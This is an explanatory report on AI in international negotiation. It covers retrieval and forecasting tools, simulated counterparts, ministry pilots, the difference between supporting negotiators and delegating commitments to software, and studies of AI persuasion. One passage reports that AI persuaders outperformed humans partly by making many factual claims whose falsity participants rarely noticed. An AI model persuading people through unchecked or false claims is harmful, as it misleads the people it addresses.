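# Diplomats and diplomacy scholars on AI as an aid to international negotiation

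## What an international negotiation involves and where AI could help

States negotiate to settle disputes, or to arrange to act together, by agreement instead of force. Each government decides what it wants and what it could accept, and its diplomats try to negotiate a text on those terms that the other side will also sign. Much of the work is reading, summarising, translating and drafting, all of which large language models (AI systems trained on text) can do. *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, a December 2025 report from Harvard's Belfer Center, lists speech drafting, the analysis of UN Security Council debates and the sorting of consular email among the jobs AI already does.

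Hardly anyone in the field objects to using software to read embassy reports faster than a desk officer can. Diplomats and scholars disagree about what else AI is useful for. Perhaps it only helps negotiators reach the same agreements sooner, or perhaps it could help states reach agreements they would otherwise miss, which would matter much more. Many diplomats welcome AI for preparing talks but warn against relying on it for trust and political judgement.

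### Subject, tool and source of power

AI also enters diplomacy in ways that have little to do with helping negotiators. Bjola (2019), in *Diplomacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, borrows a distinction from DiploFoundation, an organisation that trains diplomats, between AI as a topic that states negotiate about, a tool that diplomats use, and a force that changes the environment they work in. DiploFoundation's founder, the former diplomat Jovan Kurbalija (2025), in *History of Diplomacy and Technology*, applies much the same scheme to every communication technology since writing. With the telegraph, for example, states needed common technical standards, so they negotiated them and founded the International Telegraph Union in 1865. Ambassadors began to receive instructions from home almost instantly and lost much of their independence. Britain, which dominated the undersea cables,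 gained influence over other countries' communications.

AI is a subject of negotiation, as in talks on limiting autonomous weapons, and part of the struggle for power, as in the rivalry between the United States and China over advanced chips. It is also a tool that might help negotiators reach agreements faster or find new ones. Using it can shift power too. IP Quarterly, a German foreign-policy magazine, expects access to the best AI to help decide who succeeds in diplomacy, which is a worrying prospect for small foreign ministries.

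### From instructions to compliance

A negotiation starts at home, where a government gives its delegation a mandate setting out what to seek, what to concede and where to stop. The trade ministry may want market access while the defence ministry cares about a military base, and somebody has to settle which matters more before the delegation leaves.

The delegation next prepares by gathering facts, rereading old agreements, working out what the other side probably wants and rehearsing its arguments. AI fits most easily into this stage. The Belfer Center's *AI for Diplomats* describes a hypothetical briefing compiled from thousands of cables and news stories, which the diplomat can question, and a simulated counterpart that changes its strategy as the diplomat changes theirs. Kirill Dmitriev, the Russian president's envoy for investment and economic cooperation, described a simpler use in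 November 2026, according to the Russian news-agency report *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (ПРАЙМ, 2026). He said that one can load data into a model, ask what an agreement would look like, and then ask how to make it reflect Russia's position more fully.

In the bargaining that follows, the sides exchange offers, hint at concessions and try to judge how far they can push before the other side walks out. Some of this depends on technical detail, which software can supply quickly. Bjola describes an IBM system that answers trade negotiators' questions about rules of origin, the criteria that determine which country a product comes from. An experienced team might need days or weeks to find the same answers.

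Drafting, which turns an understanding into a text, is slow, partly because negotiators want some phrases to be precise and others to be deliberately ambiguous, so that parties who still disagree can all accept them. In talks among many states, rival versions of the same paragraph pile up. Stanzel and Voelsen (2022), in *Diplomacy and Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, suggest that text analysis could track the differences between versions and detect when separate delegations are proposing similar changes. Tracking differences saves time, but detecting similar proposals might help more, since two delegations may not have noticed that they want the same thing.

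Many agreements need approval at home after they are signed. President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and the US Senate rejected it three years later. A sensible negotiator therefore watches the other side's domestic politics as well as its delegation. Stanzel and Voelsen propose monitoring news sources automatically for signs that the press is turning against the talks or that a government is divided over them.

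The last stage is compliance. The parties have to do what they promised, and verification, which means checking that they are keeping the agreement, may go on for decades. Negotiation does not really stop even then. Stanzel and Voelsen, recalling Cardinal Richelieu's phrase *négociation continuelle*, note that when conditions change, an old settlement can lose its force and the parties can return to negotiation or war.

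### What decides the outcome

Stanzel, a former German ambassador, and Voelsen judge AI by efficiency and quality. They ask whether it produces the analysis sooner or with less effort, and whether it gives negotiators insights that decisively improve their chances. To see where such insights could come from, they sort the influences on a negotiation into power resources, strategy and the personalities of the people involved.

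Power resources include armies and economies, but also technical know-how, the skill of the diplomatic service and the circumstances of the moment. Outcomes do not depend only on which state is stronger. Small island states carry weight in climate talks because rising seas threaten them so directly, and the Cold War rivals reached agreements while they were roughly matched. Statistical analysis handles economic and military figures well but informal alliances badly. Stanzel and Voelsen add that an AI system would miss the unusually able envoy sent by a small, poorly staffed ministry.

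Stanzel and Voelsen use "strategy" to mean a state's goals and the means it picks to reach them. A government can link one dispute to another, move the talks to a different institution, bring in new participants or appeal to the public. It may also hide its goals. Its votes at the UN, its officials' travel and their public remarks can offer clues, and software can collect and compare more of these than a person can. Stanzel and Voelsen tried both forecasting and scenario-writing on real negotiations, one from the 1930s and one at the UN.

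Personality is even harder to assess. Anger, embarrassment or a well-timed lie can change the course of a meeting. Companies already profile consumers to target advertising, and a ministry could similarly profile foreign negotiators from their speeches and interviews. Stanzel and Voelsen doubt that this would be proper or work well. A label such as "prone to outbursts of rage" would be useful if true, but a few television appearances are poor evidence for it.

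### Support and delegation

This report distinguishes negotiation support from delegation. In negotiation support, AI informs or advises human negotiators, who decide what to offer and accept. In delegation, an AI system makes offers or commitments without a human approving each one. The distinction depends on who approves the offers and commitments, not on how much of the work the software does. A model could write an entire draft treaty and still be providing support, as long as a minister reads the draft and decides whether to send it. Giving even a simple program the authority to accept any tariff below 4 per cent would be delegation.

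In every diplomatic use mentioned so far, AI supports human negotiators rather than negotiating for them. Bjola wrote that the IBM system neither makes the negotiator's decisions nor conducts talks, adding "or at least not yet". Dmitriev, though enthusiastic, said that people must always check the output. Examples of AI negotiating by itself come from games. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played the board game Diplomacy online against people, writing its own messages and making its own deals. IP Quarterly reports that it scored more than double its human opponents' average. Those deals did not need parliamentary approval and were not backed by military force. AI's role in diplomacy may not stay limited to support, however. The Belfer Center's *Computational Statecraft* project aims to augment human negotiators, but its plans also include integrating "intelligent non-human agents" into high-stakes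 decision-making.

Stanzel and Voelsen object to delegating negotiation to AI more on grounds of legitimacy than because AI might make mistakes. Which goals to pursue, what to concede and what risks to run are value judgements, which in a democracy belong to people with a mandate to make them, so better models do not weaken the argument. It does seem to allow a narrower kind of delegation, in which people set the goals and the acceptable concessions and software bargains within those limits. But the limits would have to stay fixed during the talks, and governments often discover what they will settle for only as they bargain.

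### An agreement that both sides would miss

A small example shows how a tool that only advises could lead states to a deal they would not have found otherwise. The numbers are illustrative, since no government scores its interests in points.

States A and B are negotiating over two issues, X and Y, such as fishing rights in a disputed bay and the revenue from a pipeline. They can divide each in any proportion. Each state has a no-deal value, which is what it can expect if the talks fail and therefore the least it will accept.

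| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| All of issue X | 8 | 3 |
| All of issue Y | 2 | 7 |
| No-deal value | 6 | 6 |
| Result if they split both issues evenly | 5 | 5 |
| Result if A takes X and B takes Y | 8 | 7 |

Both sides would refuse an even split, though it looks fair. A would get half of 8 and half of 2, and B would get half of 3 and half of 7, so each would get 5 when it needs at least 6. Changing the percentage doesn't help as long as the same percentage applies to both issues, because A and B would each need at least 60 per cent of everything. Two competent delegations could therefore report in good faith that the gap was too wide.

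Yet if A takes all of X and B takes all of Y, A gets 8 and B gets 7, and both accept. The deals that every party prefers to no deal make up the zone of agreement. Here, every deal in that zone gives A more than two thirds of X and less than a third of Y, so negotiators who discuss only equal shares will not find one.

With only two issues to settle, a good mediator would find this trade at once, as would a tool given all the figures. But if there are forty issues, each going entirely to one side or the other, there are about a trillion possible packages, and a computer might find one that people had overlooked.

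The idea is older than language models. In *The computer as mediator*, Sebenius (1982) examined four policy negotiations in which analytic models played a part. In the law of the sea talks, for instance, negotiators used a computer model to work through differences over sharing the profits of deep-ocean mining. Sebenius concluded that models which appear independent and credible can suggest joint gains. They can also help a government leave an entrenched position, because accepting a model's results does not look like conceding to an opponent. This second route to a deal the parties would otherwise miss depends more on saving face than on calculation. More recently, the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington has been testing language models on possible agreements to end the war in Ukraine, according to the American public radio station WBGO (2025).

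Sebenius also warned that the kind of reasoning used in a model may be irrelevant where basic values or ideologies clash. A government that regards a piece of land as sacred, for example, cannot give that land a numerical score.

### When the figures are false, or there is no deal

The example also assumes that the tool has true figures. Suppose A tells it that X and Y are worth 5 each, and still demands at least 6. X alone then no longer satisfies A. B would lose least by giving up all of X and a fifth of Y, but that leaves B with 5.6, which is below its minimum. The tool therefore finds no division that satisfies both sides, and they miss a deal that would really have been worth 8 to A and 7 to B.

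A might risk such a self-defeating lie because a smaller one would benefit it. If A reports 5.5 for X and 4.5 for Y, the tool has to give it all of X and at least a ninth of Y. B still gets about 6.2 and accepts, while A's true gain rises from 8 to about 8.2. But A does not know B's minimum, so it cannot tell how much it can exaggerate without losing the deal. B has the same incentive to lie. A neutral body that kept both sides' figures secret might ease the fear of disclosure, but it would not remove that incentive.

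Stanzel and Voelsen note that parties may gain by concealing their goals or sending misleading signals. According to an essay from the Belfer Center, leaders who face predictive AI may restrict the data available about them or put out noise to confuse it. More computing power does not solve this problem, and better prediction may lead to more concealment. A tool that serves one side, as in Dmitriev's account, has to guess the other side's preferences. If it guesses well, it may propose a trade that both sides would accept, but it may never look for one if its user asks only for a draft that leans further towards the home position.

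Sometimes no deal is acceptable to both sides, even when everyone is honest. Suppose the true no-deal values are 9 for A and 5 for B. All of X gives A only 8, so A also needs half of Y, which leaves B with 3.5. No division of X and Y gives both sides at least their no-deal values, and the best a tool can do is report that.

The parties might still add something to the deal. If A takes X, B takes Y, and B also pays A something they both value at 1.5, A ends with 9.5 and B with 5.5, and both are better off than without a deal. Stanzel and Voelsen count this kind of linking of disputes as strategy. They think diplomacy differs from chess partly because the players can change the rules, join one game to another or leave the game. A language model can suggest things to add, but whether to pay or to reopen another dispute is a political choice for the government.

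Finding a deal also does not ensure that the parties will keep it. In the original trade, A could take X and then seize half of Y, leaving B with 3.5, which is less than B would have had by refusing. International law binds states, but as Stanzel and Voelsen point out, no world authority has the means to punish those that break it. Iran and six powers concluded a nuclear agreement in 2015 after years of talks. In 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from it, and the negotiators later had to begin again in changed conditions. Verification can expose a breach of such an agreement but cannot reverse it, and for weapons that run on AI, verification itself is difficult.

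## AI in preparing for talks: the tools and what trials have shown

Most of the AI tools that diplomats have tried are used before anyone makes an offer. Some retrieve states' past statements and agreements. Others forecast how states will vote, imitate the other side so that a delegation can rehearse, or check how foreign governments might react to a draft sentence. Ministries have published how many people use such tools and how many hours they save, but those figures don't show whether the tools helped anyone reach an agreement.

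### Finding what states have said before

A typical retrieval tool splits thousands of documents into short passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. When a negotiator asks a question, the software finds the passages closest to it in meaning, and a language model writes an answer from them. The search can therefore find a government's demand even when the negotiator words it differently.

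NegotiateCOP, a free website from three German ministries including the Foreign Office, offers this kind of search for climate talks. According to *Small delegations, big impact*, an announcement from Germany's development ministry (BMZ), it covers the submissions that states file with the UN climate secretariat, picks out their demands and "red lines", and shows where two parties' positions overlap. The project grew out of NegotiateAI, a similar tool for the UN talks on a plastics treaty. GIZ, the German development agency behind it, says it also tracks successive drafts and helps delegations find countries that want the same things.

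Retrieval can change a conclusion as well as save time. At a February 2026 panel, transcribed in Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026), the former intelligence analyst Nandita Balakrishnan recalled being proud of her first assessment until a mentor showed her a ten-year-old piece of data that refuted its argument. She had worked carefully but had no way of knowing that the data existed.

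Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, told the same panel about negotiating a recommendation on AI ethics among 193 countries. During a video call, she noticed that Britain and Russia had taken the same position. She phoned the British and asked whether they were happy about that, which gave them pause. A tool that maps positions could have found the match, but Ramos still had to recognize that it might embarrass the British and decide to call them.

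These tools also return only what governments have chosen to put on record. A "red line" in a public submission may be the point at which a state would actually walk away, or an opening bid that it wants others to mistake for that point.

### A customs union and a UN vote

Stanzel and Voelsen published their two experiments in January 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so the results are not a guide to what current models can do. The experiments remain useful because both used real negotiations with known outcomes.

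One concerned a plan for a customs union between Germany and Austria. Stanzel and Voelsen date the talks to 1929/30 in some places and 1930/31 in others; the German files they cite run from December 1929 to September 1931. The settlement after the First World War barred the two countries from uniting, and both governments expected France and Czechoslovakia to see a customs union as a step towards doing so. Germany and Austria prepared the plan in secret and intended to present it as a purely economic, pan-European project. In the spring of 1931 Austria's banks came close to collapse. France would help only if Austria gave up any change to its international status, and in September the German and Austrian foreign ministers abandoned the plan.

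To test whether AI could have suggested a better strategy, the German company Aleph Alpha gave its language model a short summary of an instruction that Berlin had sent to its ambassador in Paris on 17 March 1931. The ambassador was to show "not a trace of a bad conscience" if the French asked about the customs union with Austria. The model wrote five possible continuations. One was absurd, since it had Germany trying to keep Austria out. Another hinted that Germany should try to bring Czechoslovakia in, which Stanzel and Voelsen found interesting because the idea had played little part in German strategy.

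The idea was not new, however. Stanzel and Voelsen recount that Gerhard Köpke, who headed the German ministry's political department, had suggested in writing a month earlier that Germany admit both France and Czechoslovakia as equal partners. The ministry did not take this up, and the two researchers could not establish why. The model's advice would also have come late, because a Vienna newspaper revealed the plan on the same day that Berlin sent the instruction. And a model trained on modern texts may have learned historians' explanations of why the plan failed.

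Stanzel and Voelsen claim only that software can produce a batch of scenarios in moments, far more cheaply than a group of experts can, and that diplomats can throw out the silly ones. They accept that a single example proves little.

Their other experiment was a pilot project with the German Foreign Office to predict votes. In 2018 the UN General Assembly voted 94 to 59 to adopt a Russian-led resolution asking for a report on cybercrime. A year later Russia proposed starting work on a new cybercrime convention. Western governments feared that it would weaken the human-rights protections in an existing convention, and they needed to know which states might still change sides.

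The researchers collected UN General Assembly votes from the 49th to the 72nd session on contested human-rights resolutions that came back regularly. They added information about each state, such as its regime type, economy, diplomatic capacity and membership of organisations. They used a machine-learning model to find patterns associated with a change of vote. They then used the model to predict changes in the 73rd and 74th sessions and compared the predictions with the real votes.

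For the 2019 cybercrime vote, the model identified 37 of the UN's 193 members as likely to switch. Stanzel and Voelsen removed the United States, Canada and South Korea, which obviously would not, and checked the remaining 34.

| | State changed its vote | State did not change |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted a change | 21 | 13 |
| Model predicted no change | 19 | 140 |

Stanzel and Voelsen describe the forecast as correct in "a good 60 per cent of cases", meaning that 21 of the 34 listed states did change. But 40 states changed in all, so the list included only about half of them. A random list of 34 states would have included about seven, so the model seems to have found a real pattern.

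It is less clear that the list would have helped Germany. Ten of the states on it had voted for the Russian text in 2018, and Stanzel and Voelsen argue that winning them over would have put a rejection "within reach". That seems optimistic, because abstentions do not count and even if all ten had switched from yes to no, the 2018 result would still have been 84 to 69 in Russia's favour. In the actual 2019 vote, Russia's side had 15 fewer votes than in 2018 and its opponents had one more, so the resolution passed by 79 to 60.

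Stanzel and Voelsen called the results "still too vague". The model could catch most of the changes only by raising many false alarms. Stanzel and Voelsen could not explain why it worked better for some countries than for others. They also had no forecasts by diplomats to compare it with, so they could not tell whether it improved on professional judgement. Even a perfect forecast of this kind would not show what offer would change a government's mind, which is what a negotiator most wants to know.

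### What better forecasting can reach

AI forecasting has improved a lot since then. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 in the second quarter of 2025. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points more than nine times in ten. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI has probably caught up with the best human forecasters on that separate benchmark.

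A new version of the UN pilot would therefore probably do better, though it would have to predict future votes, since current models' training data may include the results of past votes. Good forecasts of other public events would help negotiators too. If the Clinton administration had known in 1996 how the Senate would vote on the test-ban treaty, it could have planned differently.

There is very little data for training or testing a model that guesses secret bargaining positions. Forecasting contests use questions with public answers, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, so the organisers can score every forecast and the forecasters can learn from their mistakes. But the least that a government would have accepted usually stays secret even after it signs a treaty. The treaty shows only that the terms were good enough. If the talks fail, outsiders often cannot tell whether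 there was no zone of agreement or whether the negotiators overlooked it.

Tesla also doesn't change its deliveries to fool a forecaster, whereas governments bluff about their minimum, and some have not yet settled on one.

### Drafts and simulated opponents

Dmitriev asks a model to move a draft agreement closer to Russia's position, which is the simplest kind of help with wording. He told reporters in November 2026 that Russian models could help prepare a "geopolitical breakthrough", according to ПРАЙМ, but he named no agreement they had helped produce. Better arguments for the home position may well be useful, but a draft that suits Russia better is a breakthrough only if the other side will still sign it. The user needs a model of the other side to estimate whether it will.

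In the Belfer Center report *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, the former diplomat Pavel Slunkin proposes that the US State Department build language-model agents based on a counterpart's past positions, official rhetoric and negotiating style. American diplomats would test proposals on the agent before talks to find possible compromises and weak arguments. The software would also scan statements by foreign ministries, leaders and state-controlled media, so that drafters could adjust wording likely to cause a backlash. This should work best for phrases that a government has publicly rejected before, but it could do harm if the software treated deliberate ambiguity as a fault.

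Slunkin's more ambitious idea is a "virtual twin" of the foreign negotiator. Diplomats could practise against it, or two AI agents could play out the talks thousands of times and recommend the most effective moves. In his invented example, the software advises that mentioning a 1963 treaty, together with joint oil-field development and a compromise on a prisoner exchange, "increases the likelihood of a deal by 34 percent".

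A real system could easily produce such a percentage, but the figure would describe deals between simulated negotiators. Running the simulation ten thousand times instead of a hundred makes the percentage steadier without making the twin any more like the actual person. To check the percentage, researchers would need many comparable real negotiations, some in which a diplomat made the recommended move and some in which nobody did, and diplomacy seldom provides those. The twin can still be useful, because a rehearsal can expose a bad argument even if its percentages mean nothing.

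The Belfer Center's MOVE 37 project is working on tools of this kind, and one of its researchers, Charlie Posniak, explained at the February panel why a chatbot alone won't do. Language models are fluent, but nobody can readily verify what they say about world politics or see why they recommend a particular clause. Posniak wants to combine them with older methods such as game theory and decision analysis, and sees three technical problems:

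- **Representation.** States can make and unmake the institutions that constrain them while they are negotiating.
- **Misrepresentation.** Negotiators lie, bluff and shape what others believe, and current methods do not handle this well.
- **Defining success.** A large negotiation has no single, coherent set of preferences for software to maximise.

Every outcome in the fishing and pipeline example had a score, but Ramos gave the panel a case in which the scoring itself was in dispute. During the UNESCO talks, a Namibian delegate objected that the draft was too individualistic and contrasted it with Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person exists through others. A program that rated drafts by their benefit to individuals would have scored the draft higher for the individualism she objected to.

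MOVE 37 is interviewing current and former diplomats and plans to develop ways of evaluating its tools. Its team presented plans but no results at the panel.

### What foreign ministries have tried

The largest published figures come from the US State Department, whose first generative AI chatbot is StateChat, according to MeriTalk. The Technology Modernization Fund (TMF), which finances technology projects across the US government, put $18.2 million into the department's generative AI programme. TMF's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work* reports that a chat tool, which it does not name, has reached 62,000 employees, and that users report saving an average of two hours a week. If all 62,000 saved that much, the total would be 124,000 hours a week, but the fund counts 20,000 across the top uses and does not explain the difference. The savings come from office work, specifically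 research and drafting cables.

Saving time does not automatically improve diplomacy. Kruchoski, who spent 16 years at the State Department, warns that bureaucracies tend to fill the saved hours with more reporting. Britain's Department for Business and Trade tested Microsoft's Copilot assistant with 1,000 staff and found small time savings overall, although some tasks took longer, and no evidence of higher productivity, according to Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025).

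In April 2026 a minister told Parliament that the British Foreign Office used AI for administration, research and filling in standard templates, but not for drafting policy advice (Parallel Parliament, *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*, 2026). The Foreign Office also commissioned a trial of AI research tools for evidence reviews and similar papers. *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools* (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial in full. The tools helped most when researchers were first looking for ideas and much less with complex questions, according to a summary in K4DD's *AI and Rapid Evidence Reviews* (2026).

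Canada's DiploAgent is more automated, since news events can trigger it to write or update a briefing without a request. GCcollab's *The DiploAgent*, a progress update on a Canadian government site, lists 23 participants and more than 50 other recipients on a mailing list. They had received over 100 products, about 80 of them daily or weekly briefs. The team saw strong signs of value but was still collecting feedback, and had found that good products took a lot of time to develop. DiploAgent can also suggest whom to meet and tailor talking points, which brings it closer to negotiation, but the pilot did not measure whether it affected talks.

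The American trial closest to negotiation was much smaller. Kruchoski describes a six-hour hackathon in which ten teams of diplomats built ten working tools, including chatbots for negotiation training. Staff heading to several embassies already use another of the tools, an interactive briefing companion. He adds that such tools "are not for high-stakes use". The hackathon showed that diplomats without programming skills can build a practice chatbot in an afternoon, but not whether people who train with it negotiate better. A training academy could test that quite easily by giving the chatbot to only half of a class.

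Weak evaluation is common across government. Robyn Scott, whose company Apolitical trains public servants, told the February panel that more than 90 per cent of the 5,000 public servants it surveyed saw great potential in AI. Seventy per cent of leaders in the survey had AI pilots or planned to start them within the year, but only 45 per cent of those leaders had any plan to evaluate the pilots.

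### Nine African countries in Bonn

In a July 2025 trial, climate negotiators from nine African countries met at the UN climate campus in Bonn and used AI to set out their priorities, question their own positions and look for common ground. The results appear in *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations*, a World Economic Forum article by the leaders of ComplexChaos, the startup that co-led the project. In feedback after the sessions, 91 per cent of participants said they had found insights they would otherwise have missed. The article also reports a 35 per cent rise in empathy and a 60 per cent cut in coordination time.

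These numbers are directly relevant to whether AI does more than save time, but they are weak evidence. The article does not give the number of participants, so 91 per cent could mean ten people out of eleven. It mentions no comparison group that prepared without the tool, such as one with a good human facilitator and the same amount of time. People are also poor judges of what they would have missed without the tool, particularly just after a session whose organisers hope for a good result. The participants were working out where they agreed with one another, which is easier than persuading an opponent.

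Even a real insight may not lead to a deal. NegotiateAI was available for the plastics talks in Geneva in August 2025, which ended without a treaty. RIFS (2025), a sustainability research institute in Potsdam, reports that terms many countries considered too weak still crossed red lines for several oil-producing states. The failure is weak evidence about the software's value, since there may have been no terms that all parties would have accepted.

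None of these trials, in the ministries or in Bonn, measured whether AI helped negotiators reach more or better agreements.

### Small delegations and rich ones

The German tools and the Bonn project both aim to help countries that cannot send dozens of experts. Climate talks can cover more than 120 agenda items in a few days and produce over 100,000 pages of material, according to the World Economic Forum article. Unlike large delegations, small ones may not have people to read this material, so a free tool that summarises and compares submissions should help them more, even if everybody uses it. GIZ's version also takes questions in several languages.

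Slunkin, by contrast, expects the states that adopt AI skilfully to gain a large advantage over their competitors. He wants the State Department to train its models on decades of its own cables, National Security Council memos and intelligence reports. A small foreign ministry has no comparable archive and cannot get one from a free website. An audience member at the February panel asked what happens if one state knows everything about the others. Michael McQuade, who directs the Belfer programme behind MOVE 37, agreed that this would be a huge part of how AI changes power structures.

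Both claims can be true of different talks. Free tools probably narrow the gap at large UN conferences, where states publish their positions and the main difficulty is reading them all. The richer side probably gains more in bilateral bargaining, where secret information matters more. Even at a UN conference, software can relieve a small delegation of only some of its work, because two diplomats still cannot attend three meetings at once.

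## Trust and judgment: what diplomats say must stay human

Diplomats who welcome AI usually add that part of the job has to stay with people. In November 2026, María Fernanda Espinosa, then a candidate for UN secretary-general, told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that AI gives diplomats information, translations and analysis, but that nothing will replace dialogue between people. She is a former president of the UN General Assembly and was twice Ecuador's foreign minister. The Foreign Service Journal (2026), the magazine of the American diplomats' association, focused its May–June issue on AI and included Mahvash Siddiqui's article "AI Should Assist, Not Replace, U.S. Diplomats".

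These statements draw on long experience, but they come from people whose own jobs are at stake. There is now other evidence on some of their claims.

### Kurbalija's argument

Jovan Kurbalija has made the case at book length. He became a diplomat in the early 1990s and wrote a master's thesis on AI in diplomacy and international law around the time that Yugoslavia, his country of origin, was breaking up. DiploFoundation, which he directs, also supplies the diplomats it trains with AI tools for negotiation, public communication and consular work, according to Digital Watch's *Kurbalija*, an interview summary on Diplo's own news site. In some of its courses, diplomats build simple AI applications themselves or negotiate imaginary AI agreements, as Kurbalija explains in *How to train diplomats for the AI era?*

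In his history of diplomacy and technology, Kurbalija reasons roughly like this:

1. New technologies have changed the tools of diplomacy but not its tasks, which are to represent a state and to negotiate for it. People once saw the printing press, the telegraph and radio as threats to diplomacy's existence, and it survived them all.
2. Agreement depends on empathy, intuition and trust. Negotiators need them to understand what the other side leaves unsaid, and machines cannot replace them.
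3. AI can supply information and a first analysis.
4. Diplomats should therefore use it for that, and concentrate on strategy, persuasion and negotiation.

He also argues that AI introduces a new kind of closeness, which he calls *cognitive proximity*. The telegraph brought ambassadors closer to their ministries, the telephone let leaders hear each other's tone of voice, and television brought foreign events to the public at home. Cognitive proximity is how close people are to each other, or to machines, in reasoning, values and emotions. They can be close in one of these and far apart in another. In the talks that led to the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement, the American energy secretary and the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, who had both been at MIT in the 1970s, could discuss centrifuges as fellow scientists while their governments remained hostile. A model may likewise follow a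 diplomat's reasoning about tariffs well and still give little weight to something her country cares about.

While writing the book, Kurbalija used AI to work through more than 2,000 pages of his notes. The more he trained it on his own writing, the more its output resembled his way of thinking. So whoever trains a ministry's model can influence how the ministry frames a problem. Kurbalija worries that a few corporations will do most of that training. "We risk having our collective knowledge privatised, commodified, and sold back to us," he told his interviewer.

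He proposes that institutions run small models on their own servers, as Diplo is doing. In a January 2026 webinar, Digital Watch's *Predictions* (2026), he argued that a ministry using a model connected to a company's central system passes on its knowledge as well as its data. An automatic summary of a meeting, for instance, captures the participants' insights.

Diplo stands to gain if ministries take this advice, but the point about secrecy is good. Kurbalija probably underestimates how much a ministry would lose by using a small model. He said in the same webinar that adding more chips would no longer produce better answers, which would make the loss small. But the best forecasting systems kept improving quickly in 2026, so a ministry that keeps everything in-house may have to accept weaker analysis. It could use the local model for its cables and bargaining limits, and a stronger commercial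 one for public documents.

### The telegraph did not write the telegram

Kurbalija's history is a weaker guide to AI than it seems, because the earlier technologies carried arguments that people had written. In 1870 Bismarck edited a telegram about a meeting between the Prussian king and the French ambassador to make it sound insulting, which helped start a war. The telegraph and the newspapers only spread the text he had edited, while a language model could also have done the editing.

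Models could already write passable diplomatic material in 2023. Slunkin's Belfer Center report says that Nathaniel Fick, then the US ambassador for cyberspace, had ChatGPT write his talking points for a meeting and compared them with his department's. He found the two "qualitatively close enough to be scary". Kurbalija himself describes AI as automating knowledge, which is a bigger change than sending messages faster. Diplomacy's survival after the telegraph is therefore weak evidence of which parts of the work people will still do.

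Slunkin agrees that diplomacy survived the internet and the smartphone, but thinks diplomats lost influence as leaders began to text one another directly and news reached the public before it reached the embassy. He writes that AI could cut foreign ministries to a "bare minimum" of staff within fifteen to twenty years. But he expects negotiation to be the hardest function to replace entirely, because diplomats must know the subject and the languages, read emotions, detect lies, invent solutions and also negotiate with their own side.

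Slunkin's staffing forecast is a professional's guess. He cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could affect about 40 per cent of jobs worldwide, but the estimate is not about foreign ministries, and AI may make workers more productive instead of replacing them. He also relies on predictions that AI would be unlikely to replace people in most work before 2040–45, though it may do so sooner. His forecast and Kurbalija's argument could both be right, since the tasks of diplomacy could remain even if most diplomats' jobs disappear.

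### Persuading a person and binding a government

Persuasion is one of the jobs Kurbalija wants diplomats to concentrate on, and AI is now very good at it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants gave their opinion on a British policy issue, discussed the issue in writing with a person or an AI model that was trying to change their mind, and then gave their opinion again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to.

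The human persuaders included championship debaters who had time to prepare and could win prizes. AI still moved opinion about 6 points further on a 100-point scale. The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written. The researchers also tested an AI restricted to human speed and message length.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds between messages | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
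|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 points lower |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points lower |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points lower |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |

The advantage seems to come from making more claims. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and restricted AI about 12. Across all groups, those that made more claims persuaded more, and the total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also bad at noticing when a persuader's claims were false.

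In 71 per cent of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the rest, which counts against one possible defence of Kurbalija, that diplomats win people over by understanding them rather than by giving them lots of facts. In the fourth experiment, AI raised over three times as much extra money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did, and participants also rated it as more empathetic.

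These were short written conversations between strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that experienced negotiators might do better, especially face to face. The effects also faded within five to ten months, and treaty talks often last longer than that. Among people the researchers surveyed again after that time, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4.

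A more basic reason the results don't transfer directly to diplomacy is that participants could change their minds without owing anyone an explanation. A trade negotiator who finds the other side's argument convincing still has her instructions, and has to persuade the ministry that issued them, and perhaps a cabinet and a parliament. Those bodies have interests that a good argument doesn't remove. The experiments undermine the claim that only people can compose a persuasive case, and AI might help her make hers at home, but a person with authority must still commit the government.

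Persuasion is only part of bargaining, since each side must also make concessions. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four language models with human negotiators and found that the models fixed on extreme positions while people adapted to their opponents, and that better models did not improve on this. *PieArena* (2026), which used business-school cases, reports that the best AI agents now negotiate about as well as MBA students. The later result makes it risky to base a permanent division of labour between diplomats and AI on the weaknesses of older models, though agreements reached in MBA exercises don't need a parliament to ratify them.

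### Three kinds of trust

When diplomats say that AI threatens trust, they may mean trust in the software, trust between negotiators, or trust in how the other side uses its own software. A ministry could fix one of these problems and still have the other two.

There is good evidence for caution about the software. IFIT (2026), an institute that works on conflict resolution, scored six leading models as advisers to peacemakers. ChatGPT came top with 47 out of 100, and Mistral came last with about 30. Five of the six had improved since the previous year. IFIT's Mark Freeman and Justin Kosslyn want companies to change the models' training and standing instructions, so they evidently think the weaknesses can be fixed. They are concerned because local peacemakers already use these models as frontline advisers.

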